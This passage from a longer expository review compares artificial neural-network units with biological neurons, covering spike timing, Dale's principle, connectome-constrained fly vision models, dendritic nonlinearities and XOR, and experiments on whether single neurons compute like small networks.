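3. Compare the two versions in situations that neither was fitted to, ideally including interventions such as silencing a group of cells.

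If the simple version does as well as the detailed one, its weights have made up for the missing detail, and the modeller can leave it out for that purpose. If no setting of the weights closes the gap, the detail contributed to the result. A detail can improve a network's score on a task without improving its match to a brain, or the reverse.

### Putting the details back

**Spike timing.** If the integrate-and-fire neuron above receives two inputs at once, each raising its voltage by 8 millivolts, the voltage reaches 16 and the neuron fires. If the second input arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, the effect of the first has decayed to 4.9, so the total is 12.9 and the neuron stays silent. The neuron fires only if the inputs arrive within about 2.7 milliseconds of each other. A unit that receives firing rates gives the same output in both cases. Some brain circuits clearly depend on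 such differences. Mammals, for example, locate low-pitched sounds partly by comparing when they reach each ear, a difference of less than a millisecond.

Researchers can build networks of spiking units, each with a voltage that leaks, adds up incoming spikes and resets. Because their output is all-or-none, these units are as hard to train as Rosenblatt's threshold units. The usual remedy is a "surrogate gradient", which treats the jump as a smooth curve in the training calculation, though the unit still spikes when the network runs.

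It is unclear how much the exact spikes matter outside such specialised circuits. Large groups of neurons often vary together. In the motor system of a sea slug during an escape, between five and eight shared patterns account for 80% of the variation across the recorded neurons (Humphries, 2020, *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*). One interpretation is that the circuit operates on those few patterns and individual spikes are a noisy way of carrying them, in which case smooth rates would lose very little. But the number of patterns falls when researchers divide the recording into longer time steps, so the choice of time step can help produce the result. Humphries suspects that brains rely on both shared patterns and individual spikes.

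**Excitatory and inhibitory cells.** A neuron generally releases the same neurotransmitter at all its synapses, so nearly all neurons either excite their targets or inhibit them. This is Dale's principle. A unit in an ordinary artificial network can have both positive and negative outgoing weights. The principle doesn't limit what a large enough network can compute, because two units with the same inputs, one excitatory and one inhibitory, can replace any unit with mixed signs. But it makes networks harder to train. *Exploring neural oscillations during speech perception via surrogate gradient spiking neural networks* (2024) notes that imposing it typically reduces performance slightly. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) describe a learning rule that follows the principle in *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*,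 and it also scores slightly below its benchmarks.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace part of the problem to earlier designs that fixed each unit's sign, excitatory or inhibitory, before training. They let training choose the sign and started from gentler weights. Their recurrent network, in which units feed back to one another, then matched an ordinary one on 20 tasks that test working memory and decision-making. When trained on four of the tasks in sequence for ten rounds, it forgot less of what it had learned. In a simple choice between two signals, its units formed two groups with excitation inside each group and inhibition between them, a structure many neuroscientists already use to model such decisions.

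Abel and Ullman (2026), in *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint*, split every unit into an "on" channel for positive values and an "off" channel for negative ones, as the retina does for light and dark. On Tiny ImageNet, a test with 200 kinds of object, their network classified 42.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network with the same number of hidden units. The two networks differ in both the constraint on signs and the pairing of channels, so the pairing alone might explain the gain.

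These results concern performance, but neuroscientists have also tested whether Dale's principle makes a model match a brain better. They fitted recurrent networks to activity recorded from six areas of the mouse cortex, then used them to predict how the animals would behave when light shut down one area. An ordinary network reproduced normal activity better, but a network with spikes, Dale's principle and inhibitory connections confined to each area made better predictions about the shutdowns, which it had never been fitted to. Most of the improvement came from Dale's principle and the local inhibition, and the spikes added little. The light acts on a particular type of cell, so a model without cell types gets the light's direct effects wrong. This is good evidence that such biological detail matters for predicting interventions, and that a model can fit ordinary recordings closely without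 it.

**Neuromodulators.** Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin can reach many cells at once and change how readily they fire, or how easily their synapses change, for seconds or longer. In the earlier worked example, the weighted inputs came to 0.9 and the bias was −0.5, so the output was 0.4. If a modulator lowers the bias to −1, the total becomes −0.1 and the unit outputs 0, although no weight has changed. The same wiring can therefore give different outputs for the same input at different times. An ordinary network can imitate this effect if it has an extra input that shifts many biases together.

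Dopamine also affects learning, and its wiring seems to matter there. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, simulated the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that links odours to reward and punishment. In the simulation, a synapse weakens if its sending cell is active when dopamine arrives. Flies have separate groups of dopamine neurons for reward and punishment. When Liu scrambled the connections of the two groups, the share of the 60 odours that the model remembered fell by 22 to 40 percentage points, depending on how the models were tuned. Whittington and Dorrell classify neuromodulation in general as a matter of implementation, but they also credit recordings of dopamine neurons with revealing one of the brain's learning algorithms.

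Brains have many loops, which purely feedforward networks leave out. In these networks, signals travel only from input to output, and nothing remains once the input has gone. The fly keeps track of its heading with a ring of neurons in which a "bump" of activity marks the current direction and persists in the dark. Liu modelled 155 neurons of this circuit under 400 different settings of the cells' unmeasured properties. The bump persisted in 42% of the settings with the real wiring, but in none when Liu rewired the whole circuit at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. The computation here depends on the pattern of loops. Many artificial networks also have loops, so the omission comes from particular network designs, not from the artificial neuron itself.

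**Chemistry inside the cell.** Fitch's main evidence is that some memories last a lifetime, while changes in the strength of a synapse last for hours or days, and the tiny spines on which most excitatory synapses sit probably keep a changed shape for a few months at most. He concludes that synapses can't be the only long-term store and that cells also hold information in their branches and in chemical marks that control their genes. He doesn't accept the more radical suggestion that neurons write memories into DNA or RNA sequences, because no known mechanism could translate a pattern of synapses into such a code.

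This is a serious objection to treating a weight as a model of one physical synapse. It is less serious for a model of behaviour, because a weight that stays fixed after training can represent whatever keeps a memory stable, including chemistry. Artificial neurons might also leave out calculations that a cell's chemistry performs from moment to moment, but Fitch doesn't compare networks with and without those calculations.

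### The fruit fly's visual system

The fruit fly allows a stricter test because researchers have used electron microscopy to map much of its wiring, synapse by synapse. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which cells connect and through how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is or how quickly each cell responds.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network with one unit for each of 45,669 neurons in the parts of the visual system that detect motion. The neurons belong to 64 types. Each unit follows a simple equation:

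τ·dV/dt = −V + V₀ + (light input) + Σ s·a·N·max(U, 0)

V is the unit's voltage, V₀ is its resting voltage and τ is its time constant. The sum runs over the cells that connect to the unit. U is the voltage of the sending cell, N is the number of synapses between the two cells, s is +1 or −1 and a is the strength of one synapse. The connectome supplies N, and genetic data supply s. All cells of a type share the same τ and V₀, and all connections from one type to another share the same a. That leaves 734 unknown numbers for about 1.5 million connections, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

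Unlike a standard unit, f(w·x + b), these units have a voltage that changes over time, but they have no spikes, dendrites or neuromodulators. Many neurons in the early part of the fly's visual system don't spike, so leaving out spikes matters less here than it might elsewhere.

The team found the 734 numbers by training the network, with backpropagation, to estimate motion in clips from an animated film. They used no recordings of neural activity. Because different sets of numbers might do the task equally well, they trained 50 versions and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 types where experiments had settled the answer, and the best single version got 30 right. The models also identified the fly's motion detectors, called T4 and T5 cells. T4 cells respond to moving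 bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes for four directions. The models also made errors, such as predicting the wrong response to a flash in one of T5's input cells.

Lappalainen and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which were necessary. Networks with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted the preference for light or dark, but not the preferred direction of motion. Networks built only from which cell types connect, and not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly even after training. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and likewise for T5, did not make the predictions worse. Merging all excitatory types into one, and all inhibitory types into another, made them about as bad as those from random values. So the model doesn't need a lot of detail about single cells, but it does need the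 wiring, the cell types and the training.

A simulation helps explain why the wiring is so informative. The team built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct the networks' activity from their connections and task. The reconstructed activity had a correlation of 0.85 with the original when each unit connected to only 10% of its possible partners, and 0.38 when each connected to 80%. Sparse wiring, which is typical of brains, leaves a network fewer ways to perform a task.

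It still leaves several, however. The T4 cells that should detect upward motion did so in one group of the 50 models, preferred downward motion in a second, and had no preference in a third. The three groups' average errors on the training task were very close, at 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357. A network that always reports no motion would score 5.77, according to Liu, so even the good models estimate motion rather badly, and the case for them rests on how well they match the cells.

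Karaneen and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained connectome-constrained models and found that the group with the lowest error didn't reliably match the real cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) give a theoretical explanation of why this can happen in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They trained a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" with the same wiring but different cell and synapse properties, and found that the wiring often wasn't enough to determine the activity. Recording from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the ambiguity.

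Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested the 50 original models on visual illusions, including one in which a pattern swaps light and dark at each step and seems to move backwards to both flies and people. Many of the models showed the same reversal, but so did convolutional networks without any fly wiring, so this result is not evidence that the wiring matters. Flies also turn when they see a certain stationary pattern of brightness gradients. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would show this response to both versions of the pattern. None did, nor did the convolutional networks. Silencing T4 and T5 largely destroyed the ability to judge motion in film clips in most of the models, but not in ten of them, so even models with the same wiring and training rely on different cells.

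Other researchers have asked whether the fly's wiring is better than a scrambled version of it. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the real wiring's early advantage in training disappears once all the networks start from the same random values and the scrambled network keeps each cell's number of connections, although the training runs were very short. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), networks with scrambled wiring and no limit on connection length recognise shapes better than networks with the real wiring. The real wiring does better only when the networks it is compared with have a similar limit on length. This fits Whittington and Dorrell's emphasis on the resources that long axons require.

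Modellers often choose a network's unknown parameters so that the real wiring works, then use the same parameters for the scrambled wiring. Liu showed that this comparison is unfair by rotating the wiring of the visual model by half a turn. A rotated network can do the task almost as well as the original, as long as the network that reads its output also changes. With the original parameters, it had a typical error of 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real wiring and 5.74 for a scrambled version. The comparison therefore ranked a nearly equivalent network below a scrambled one for all 50 models. Lappalainen and colleagues trained most of their reduced networks separately, and their main evidence is the match with real cells, so this criticism weakens their conclusions less than it weakens claims based only on scrambling.

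The fly's mushroom body shows how much can depend on one unmeasured property. When Liu tuned a model of it until it learned, the real connections from its odour-coding cells outperformed scrambled ones by 9 percentage points. The real connections did 9 points worse than scrambled ones when Liu allowed only settings consistent with what biologists know about the excitability of each cell subtype. Recordings suggest that one subtype makes up about 44% of the active cells. With shares near that figure, the model with the real wiring learned properly in only 1 of 120 settings, while the scrambled versions did so in about a third. Real flies learn odours with this wiring, so the model must be missing something. One possibility Liu suggests is inhibition that acts differently on each subtype.

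## Can one biological neuron do more than one artificial unit?

The models of the fly's visual system leave out dendrites, which are one reason to take seriously Rosenblatt's warning that a single neuron might do the work of a network of his units. The classic test is XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. No single threshold unit can compute XOR, so a neuron that computes it does more than such a unit.

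### Why a threshold unit cannot compute XOR

A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. To compute XOR, its weights and threshold would have to meet four conditions at once:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ can't be negative. Each input alone must make the unit fire, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Their sum is then greater than 2θ, which is at least θ because θ isn't negative. But the unit must not fire when both inputs are on, so w₁ + w₂ can't be greater than θ. No weights and threshold meet all these conditions, so no training method can find them.

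Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve or a rectified linear function doesn't help. These functions never fall as the total rises, so the output exceeds a given cut-off exactly when the total exceeds some threshold, and the proof still applies.

Artificial networks solve the problem by adding a hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. If the hidden layer contains an OR unit and an AND unit, an output unit can compute XOR with a weight of 1 from OR, a weight of −1 from AND and a threshold of 0.5.

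A single unit could also compute XOR if its output rose and then fell as its total input increased. If both weights are 1, the total is 0, 1 or 2, and a function that gives 0, 1 and 0 for these totals computes XOR with no hidden layer. Some dendrites in the human cortex respond roughly this way, more strongly to moderate input than to strong input. Suppose such a dendrite adds 10 millivolts at the soma when one input is active but only 3 when both are, and the soma needs 5 to fire. The cell then fires for either input alone but not for both.

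### Branches that saturate

Even a dendrite with no special channels does more than add up its inputs. The current through an excitatory synapse shrinks as the local voltage rises towards about 0 millivolts, where the current stops. Neighbouring synapses that are active together raise the voltage, so each adds less than it would alone. Cazé and Stimberg (2021), in *Neurons with dendrites can perform linearly separable computations*, simulated a cell with two such dendrites. Active synapses spread over both dendrites, with a total strength of 10 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), raised the voltage at the cell body to −52.5 millivolts. Synapses ten times as strong in total, but all on one dendrite, raised it only to −54 millivolts.

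This saturation is enough to let a neuron do some tasks that a threshold unit cannot. Suppose a neuron receives four inputs, for square, circle, red and blue, and should fire for a shape and a colour but not for two shapes or two colours. A threshold unit cannot do this. The weights of square and red would have to add up to more than its threshold θ, and so would those of circle and blue, so all four weights would add up to more than 2θ. But the weights of square and circle could add up to at most θ, and so could those of red and blue, so the same four weights would add up to at most 2θ. A neuron can do the task if the shapes connect to one dendrite and the colours to another. If each dendrite contributes at most 1, however many of its inputs are on, a soma that needs a total of 2 to fire will do so only when both dendrites are active.

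Researchers in France tried a task of this kind on real neurons, using laser beams to release the neurotransmitter glutamate at chosen points on a cell. According to Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected*, the neurons responded only when stimulation representing a shape coincided with stimulation representing a colour. The researchers chose what each point represented, so the experiment shows that the cell has this ability but not that the brain uses it.

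Saturating dendrites also help with tasks that a threshold unit can do. Cazé and Stimberg consider a neuron that should fire if one special input and at least one other input are on. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and the weights are whole numbers of at least 1. The 999 ordinary inputs must not fire the unit by themselves, so the threshold is at least 1,000. The special input and any one other input must reach the threshold, so the special weight has to be at least 999. It's doubtful that a synapse can hold a strength that large and precise. With two saturating dendrites, all the weights can be equal, as long as the special input has a dendrite to itself.

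### How dendrites generate spikes

Dendrites also contain voltage-gated channels, which can produce spikes of their own. The most important for this argument is the channel of the NMDA receptor, which responds to glutamate, the brain's main excitatory neurotransmitter. Other glutamate receptors open as soon as glutamate binds to them, but at resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the NMDA receptor's channel, and only a rise in the local voltage drives it out. The channel therefore conducts only if glutamate has arrived and the branch is already partly excited, usually by neighbouring synapses. The current through it raises the voltage further, which unblocks more NMDA receptors nearby. If enough synapses are active, this feedback produces an NMDA spike.

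Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, distinguish three types of dendritic spike by the channels that cause them:

| Type | Where it starts | How long it lasts | How far it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMDA spike | Individual branches | 50 to 100 milliseconds | About 30 micrometres |
| Calcium spike | The apical dendrite, the long one that rises from the soma | Tens to hundreds of milliseconds | Can reach the soma and cause a burst of ordinary spikes |
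| Sodium spike | Anywhere in the dendrites | A few milliseconds | Mostly stays local |

The effect of an input therefore depends on which other inputs are active nearby. As Stingl and colleagues explain, two inputs on different branches may simply add up at the soma, while the same inputs close together on one branch can produce much more than their sum. Some branches are also sensitive to order and respond particularly strongly when more than three neighbouring synapses become active in quick succession from the tip towards the soma, whereas an artificial unit gives the same output for either order.

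Ordinary spikes also travel backwards from the soma into the dendrites. If one reaches the apical dendrite at the same time as synaptic input there, the two can trigger a calcium spike, which typically makes the cell fire a burst. In the cortex, the lower dendrites mostly receive sensory signals and the far end of the apical dendrite mostly receives feedback from other cortical areas, so a burst can mark moments when the two inputs coincide. A standard artificial unit would just add them together. Separately from what the cell computes, some theories of learning propose that the apical dendrite carries error signals.

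### The neuron as a two-layer network

If each branch transforms its own input before the soma adds up the results, a neuron looks like a small artificial network. The branches are the hidden layer and the soma is the output unit. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *CA1 pyramidal neuron*, tested this idea on a simulated pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex and the hippocampus. Theirs was a biophysical model of a hippocampal cell, which divides the neuron into short pieces, each with its own voltage, channels and receptors. They activated dozens of synapses at high frequency, in many different arrangements across the apical dendrites, and recorded how fast the cell fired. A simple formula predicted the firing rate:

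y = g(a₁·s(n₁) + a₂·s(n₂) + … + aₖ·s(nₖ))

Here the branches are the cell's several dozen long, thin end branches, and n₁ is the number of active synapses on branch 1. The function s is a sigmoid, a curve that stays low, rises steeply and then levels off. The numbers a₁ to aₖ reflect how strongly each branch affects the soma, and g converts the total into a firing rate.

To illustrate the formula with made-up numbers, let s(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(n − 4))) and give every branch the same influence. Eight active synapses on one branch contribute s(8), or almost exactly 1. The same eight synapses spread evenly over four branches contribute 4 × s(2), or about 0.07. Concentrating synapses helps only up to a point, since sixteen on one branch still contribute about 1, while eight on each of two branches contribute about 2. A point neuron would respond identically to all arrangements of the same number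 of synapses.

The formula describes a simulation, so researchers next looked for the same behaviour in real cells. Polsky, Mel and Schiller, in *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells*, stimulated pairs of sites on thin dendrites of pyramidal neurons from the rat cortex. Inputs close together on one branch summed sigmoidally, while inputs far apart or on different branches summed linearly. These results rule out a neuron that simply pools all its inputs. They don't fully confirm the two-layer formula, because it counts only the number of active synapses on each branch, and distant inputs on the same branch also summed linearly.

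Branches could still fail to be independent if spikes travelling back from the soma disturbed them all. Behabadi and Mel (2014), in *Mechanisms underlying subunit independence in pyramidal neuron dendrites*, tested this in a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. They could predict each dendrite's output almost perfectly from its own inputs, and changing the rate of these spikes 100-fold made hardly any difference.

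The two-layer description also works for some other simulated cells. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* tests it directly on firing rates. Ten synapses on each of two branches received random spikes at up to 40 a second for half a second. A two-layer model was sufficient to predict the firing rate, but a point neuron was not. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* extends the scheme to a type of inhibitory cell by giving it two kinds of branches, some that amplify their inputs and some that saturate. But *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* reports that a one-layer model predicts the voltage of a simulated granule cell with 95% accuracy. Granule cells are small neurons in the cerebellum, so compact that their dendrites barely differ in voltage. The answer therefore varies between neurons, and most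 of the evidence for complex cells comes from large pyramidal ones.

Two layers still don't guarantee that a neuron can compute XOR. If all the inputs are excitatory, and s and g never decrease as their inputs increase, adding an input can't lower the output. XOR requires the output to drop when a second input joins the first, so the neuron needs either inhibition or a dendrite whose response can fall as its input increases. The shape-and-colour task doesn't require this drop, so simple saturation can solve it.

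A single unit can compute XOR if it receives a third input equal to the product x₁·x₂, with weights of 1, 1 and −2. Its total is then 1 if exactly one of the original inputs is on and 0 otherwise. A dendritic branch that responds only to coinciding inputs supplies something close to such a product. *Kernel Memory Networks* (2022) shows that the two-layer neuron and some related models are special cases of a unit that receives extra inputs computed from the original ones. In a network of point neurons, separate units have to compute those extra inputs.

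### The falling response in human dendrites

Most of what researchers know about active dendrites comes from rodents. Gidon et al. (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, recorded from upper-layer pyramidal cells in slices of human cortex and found a previously undescribed type of calcium spike. Unlike ordinary, all-or-none spikes, these were largest when the current into the dendrite was just strong enough to trigger them, and shrank as the current increased.

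The recordings establish the unusual response, but the XOR result comes from a model. Fişek and Häusser (2020), in *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, describe the model as simplified and say it shows that such dendrites can compute XOR "in principle". If two inputs each bring the dendrite near its threshold, either one alone would produce a large calcium spike, but both together would produce a small one. To show that a human neuron does this, an experimenter would have to activate two sets of its synapses and find the same pattern.

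Even in the model, the answer depends on where the inputs arrive. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the apical dendrite computes something like XOR while the soma computes OR. The same two inputs could thus affect the same cell differently, so it would be misleading to call the whole neuron an XOR device.

It is unclear how special human dendrites are. Fişek and Häusser compare the recordings with those of Beaulieu-Laroche's group, which found that dendrites of human layer 5 cells are less excitable than those of rats. The calcium spikes in the upper layers also resemble spikes in the rodent cerebellum. Samples of living human tissue are rare because they come from surgery on patients with conditions such as epilepsy or brain tumours, and the patients differ in age, illness and medication. However, human neurons are larger,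 and size alone may give them more branches that work independently. A simulated human cell could generate about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell of the same type.

### A deep network that imitates one cell

The two-layer formula predicts average firing rates. Strouse objected in *Hierarchical Linear-Nonlinear Cascade Models of Dendritic Integration and Somatic Membrane Potential* that nobody had tested such models on changing rates or on the full time course of the voltage. A neuron in a brain receives thousands of inputs at irregular times, and the exact timing of its spikes may matter.

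*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes work that Beniaguev published with Idan Segev and Michael London in 2021. The team simulated a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell in great detail and recorded its response to many input patterns. They then trained artificial networks to predict the response, millisecond by millisecond, from the same inputs. The networks had up to 256 units per layer, and the team kept adding layers (*How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron*, Quanta Magazine, 2021).

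The networks were temporally convolutional, meaning that their detectors slide along time instead of across a picture. The input is a grid with one row for every synapse and one column for every millisecond. The networks needed five to eight layers to match the cell well. One of them had seven layers and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. Each layer had 128 channels, where a channel is one detector and its outputs over time. This network also predicted the cell's response well on inputs very different from those in training.

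Two comparisons help identify where the depth comes from. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough. An integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no dendrites, needed only one hidden unit. So the method does not produce depth for every spiking cell. The NMDA receptors are the most likely cause, because whether one opens depends on what its neighbours have done over the past tens of milliseconds and on the shape of the branch.

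The popular claim that one neuron is equivalent to about a thousand artificial ones comes from a network that imitates a cortical neuron with seven layers of 128 channels, or 896 units. The claim is misleading because the network's adjustable parts differ from the neuron's. Connecting the seven layers takes at least 6 × 128 × 128, or 98,304 weights, even if every detector spans a single time step. Beniaguev estimates that a cortical neuron has around 10,000 synapses, and cites evidence that only about one in ten has a substantial effect on the soma. Most of the network's weights describe the cell's shape and ion channels, which stay the same whatever the cell learns. An ordinary network with that many free weights can learn far more functions than one cell can.

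The number of layers a network needs to imitate a neuron is also a questionable measure of how much the neuron computes. A network would need many layers to predict the motion of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), but the pendulum isn't solving a problem. The number of layers also depends on the network's units and the precision required. A rectified linear network needs many units to approximate the product of two numbers, even though multiplication is a simple operation.

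AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* describes a 2026 study by the same Jerusalem group, which measures the complexity of human neurons by how hard it is for an artificial network to reproduce their responses. Segev concludes that a human neuron is "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The measurement is better evidence that the neuron is sophisticated than that it computes. To show that the complexity is useful, researchers have to give a neuron a task.

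### Teaching a simulated neuron

Aizenbud and colleagues (2026), in *What can a neuron compute*, did this with a detailed model of a rat layer 5 cell. Their method, TwinProp, trains the model through a deep network that imitates it, a "digital twin":

1. Train a deep network to reproduce the simulated cell's responses to the millisecond.
2. Present a task and use the twin to calculate how a small change in each synapse would affect the error.
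3. Adjust the strengths of the synapses, and their locations on the dendrites, to reduce the error.

The twin is differentiable, unlike a spiking simulation, so backpropagation can run through it. Beniaguev's thesis already contained a first attempt to use this method to place synapses on a cell so that it computes XOR.

The trained neuron classified natural-looking images and sounds considerably better than a perceptron or a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also learned XOR, random logical functions and 10-bit parity, which is true if an odd number of ten inputs are on. Performance dropped markedly when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and voltage-gated channels from the dendrites, or simplified the dendrites' shape. Harder tasks engaged these mechanisms across more of the cell. This is better evidence of useful computation than the number of layers an artificial network needs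 to imitate a neuron, because here the cell's output solves a problem.

Parity gives a rough idea of how large a network one neuron can match. It is difficult for a single unit because changing any one of the ten inputs always flips the answer. But a network can compute it with ten hidden threshold units, where the first fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on up to ten. The output unit adds their signals with alternating signs, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 if three inputs are on and 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 if four are. On this task, then, the simulated neuron matches a network of eleven units and 110 weights, which is impressive for one cell but far smaller than a network of 896 units.

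It is unclear how far this carries over to brains. The neuron is simulated, and an error in its channels or receptors could give it abilities that real cells lack. Real neurons have shown some of the underlying abilities in experiments, including separate summation in branches and success on a shape-and-colour task. Recordings from living animals also suggest that dendrites compute partly on their own, according to Scientific American. But these experiments involved much simpler computations than ten-bit parity or image recognition.

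The training is also unlike anything known in biology. Each synapse receives a correction calculated from a complete model of the cell, so TwinProp shows what a neuron could do if its synapses were set well. A weaker learning rule may never find those settings. Researchers trained a detailed layer 5 model with a version of Rosenblatt's perceptron rule, and it classified patterns only about as well as a perceptron, despite its nonlinear dendrites. Beniaguev got a more encouraging result with a simpler cell, an integrate-and-fire neuron to which he added dendritic filtering and several contacts from each incoming axon. With a simple and biologically plausible rule, it learned to spike at precise times in response to particular input patterns.

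The last doubt is whether the neuron does better because of its dendrites or because it has more synapses. On XOR and parity, extra synapses don't help a point neuron, because all the synapses from one input act as a single weight. The neuron's success on these tasks must therefore come from its dendrites. On images and sounds, however, part of its lead over a perceptron may come from having more adjustable weights. A perceptron has one weight per input, while a neuron with branches can place several synapses from the same input on different branches and adjust each one separately.

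### Equal numbers of weights

A fairer comparison gives networks with and without dendrites the same number of weights. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, did this with a simplified dendritic neuron:

h = f(w₁·x + b₁) + f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + f(wₖ·x + bₖ)

Each term is one dendrite, which works exactly like an ordinary unit with its own weights, but the neuron sends only the sum of its K dendrites to the next layer.

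A layer of eight ordinary units with eight inputs has 8 × 8 = 64 weights. If each neuron has four dendrites, a layer of four neurons with four inputs also has 64, since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In general, the number of neurons has to shrink by the square root of K. Wu and colleagues modified ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network for recognising images, in this way and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

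| Dendrites per neuron | Neurons, compared with the original | Accuracy, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Baseline |
| 4 | 1/2 | Similar |
| 16 | 1/4 | Similar |
| 64 | 1/8 | Below the range in which accuracy held up |

Adding dendrites therefore did not noticeably improve what a network could do with a given number of weights. The pattern was the same when the team removed 85% of the weights from each network, and they reached similar conclusions with transformers and speech networks.

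This appears to conflict with a study by Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi (2025). They built networks in which each dendrite receives only part of the input, as real dendrites do, and found that these networks matched or beat ordinary ones at classifying images while using far fewer weights. The 2026 study, which Poirazi co-wrote, offers an explanation. Chavlis and Poirazi changed both the nonlinear branches and the pattern of connections, and did not isolate the effect of sparse connections. Wu and colleagues think that sparse connections, and less redundancy among small dendrites, account for most of the gains in this and earlier work. If they are right, an ordinary network with suitably sparse connections should do about as well.

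The nonlinear dendrites do reduce communication, because a network with a quarter as many neurons has a quarter as many outputs to send from layer to layer. On a computer chip this saves a lot of energy, since adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. A brain could benefit from less communication too, given the resources that long axons require, which Whittington and Dorrell emphasise.

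A pyramidal neuron can do more than an artificial unit, but the advantage largely disappears when the comparison is made per connection, at least for recognising photographs. Given this result, matching one synapse to one weight may be a better approximation than matching one neuron to one unit, although both ignore the chemistry inside a synapse.

This result may not fully apply to real dendrites. The model dendrites in the 2026 study have no memory, whereas an NMDA spike can last 100 milliseconds and depends on the order in which inputs arrive. The human dendrites' responses can also fall as the input grows, but the model dendrites' never do. Because photographs don't change over time, ImageNet can't reveal any advantage that comes from timing. Predicting the simulated layer 5 cell's output required 153 milliseconds of input history, so tasks with changing inputs, such as recognising speech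 from spikes, would be a better test for any such advantage.

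## Do dendrites compute independently in living brains?

Most of the evidence that a single neuron works like a small two-layer network comes from tissue slices and simulations. A neuron could have this ability but rarely use it in a living brain, because its dendritic branches would need to receive the right pattern of input and their results would have to reach the soma.

Recordings from living animals can help, but they are easy to misread. Branches that work independently will still show the same activity if they receive the same input, and a branch can have activity of its own that doesn't affect when the neuron fires. So comparing activity in the dendrites and soma isn't enough to tell whether the dendrites compute anything.

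### Why slices and simulations can't settle it

A pyramidal neuron in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex, receives around 8,000 excitatory inputs, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026). Cutting a brain slice severs many of the axons that carry these inputs, and experimenters then typically stimulate a few neighbouring synapses on an otherwise quiet cell. In a living animal, inputs arrive constantly and keep many channels open, which makes the membrane leakier and changes how far a signal spreads. Neuromodulators also alter the dendrites as the animal's state changes.

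Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues showed in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* that slice-style tests can poorly predict a neuron's behaviour under realistic input. They varied the strength of the NMDA receptors in a detailed model of a layer 2/3 cell to make three versions. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses fired one after another, the response was smaller than the sum of the inputs in one version, about equal to it in another and larger in the third. But when all three received lifelike input through more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, the voltage at the soma was nearly the same in each, apart from a slight offset. Conversely, two versions that differed only in whether their NMDA receptors become less responsive after use behaved alike in the slice-style test but quite differently under lifelike input, which often activates the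 same synapse several times.

The team then looked for the simplest formula that predicts the soma's voltage under lifelike input. A formula that smooths each input over time, takes a weighted sum and passes the total through a single curve explained just over 90% of the variance. A formula with 23 subunits in six layers explained only 91.5%. In a simulated pyramidal cell from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, a single subunit explained more than 90% and two layers explained more than 95%.

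By this measure the neuron is close to an artificial unit whose inputs fade over time. The NMDA receptors had a large effect, but mainly by making excitatory inputs stronger and longer-lasting, which a modeller can represent with larger weights and slower decay. However, Ujfalussy and colleagues switched off the cell's spikes for this analysis, and the extra subunits mostly helped to predict the largest voltages. A neuron is likely to fire at those voltages, so a formula could miss only 10% of the variance and still get many spikes wrong.

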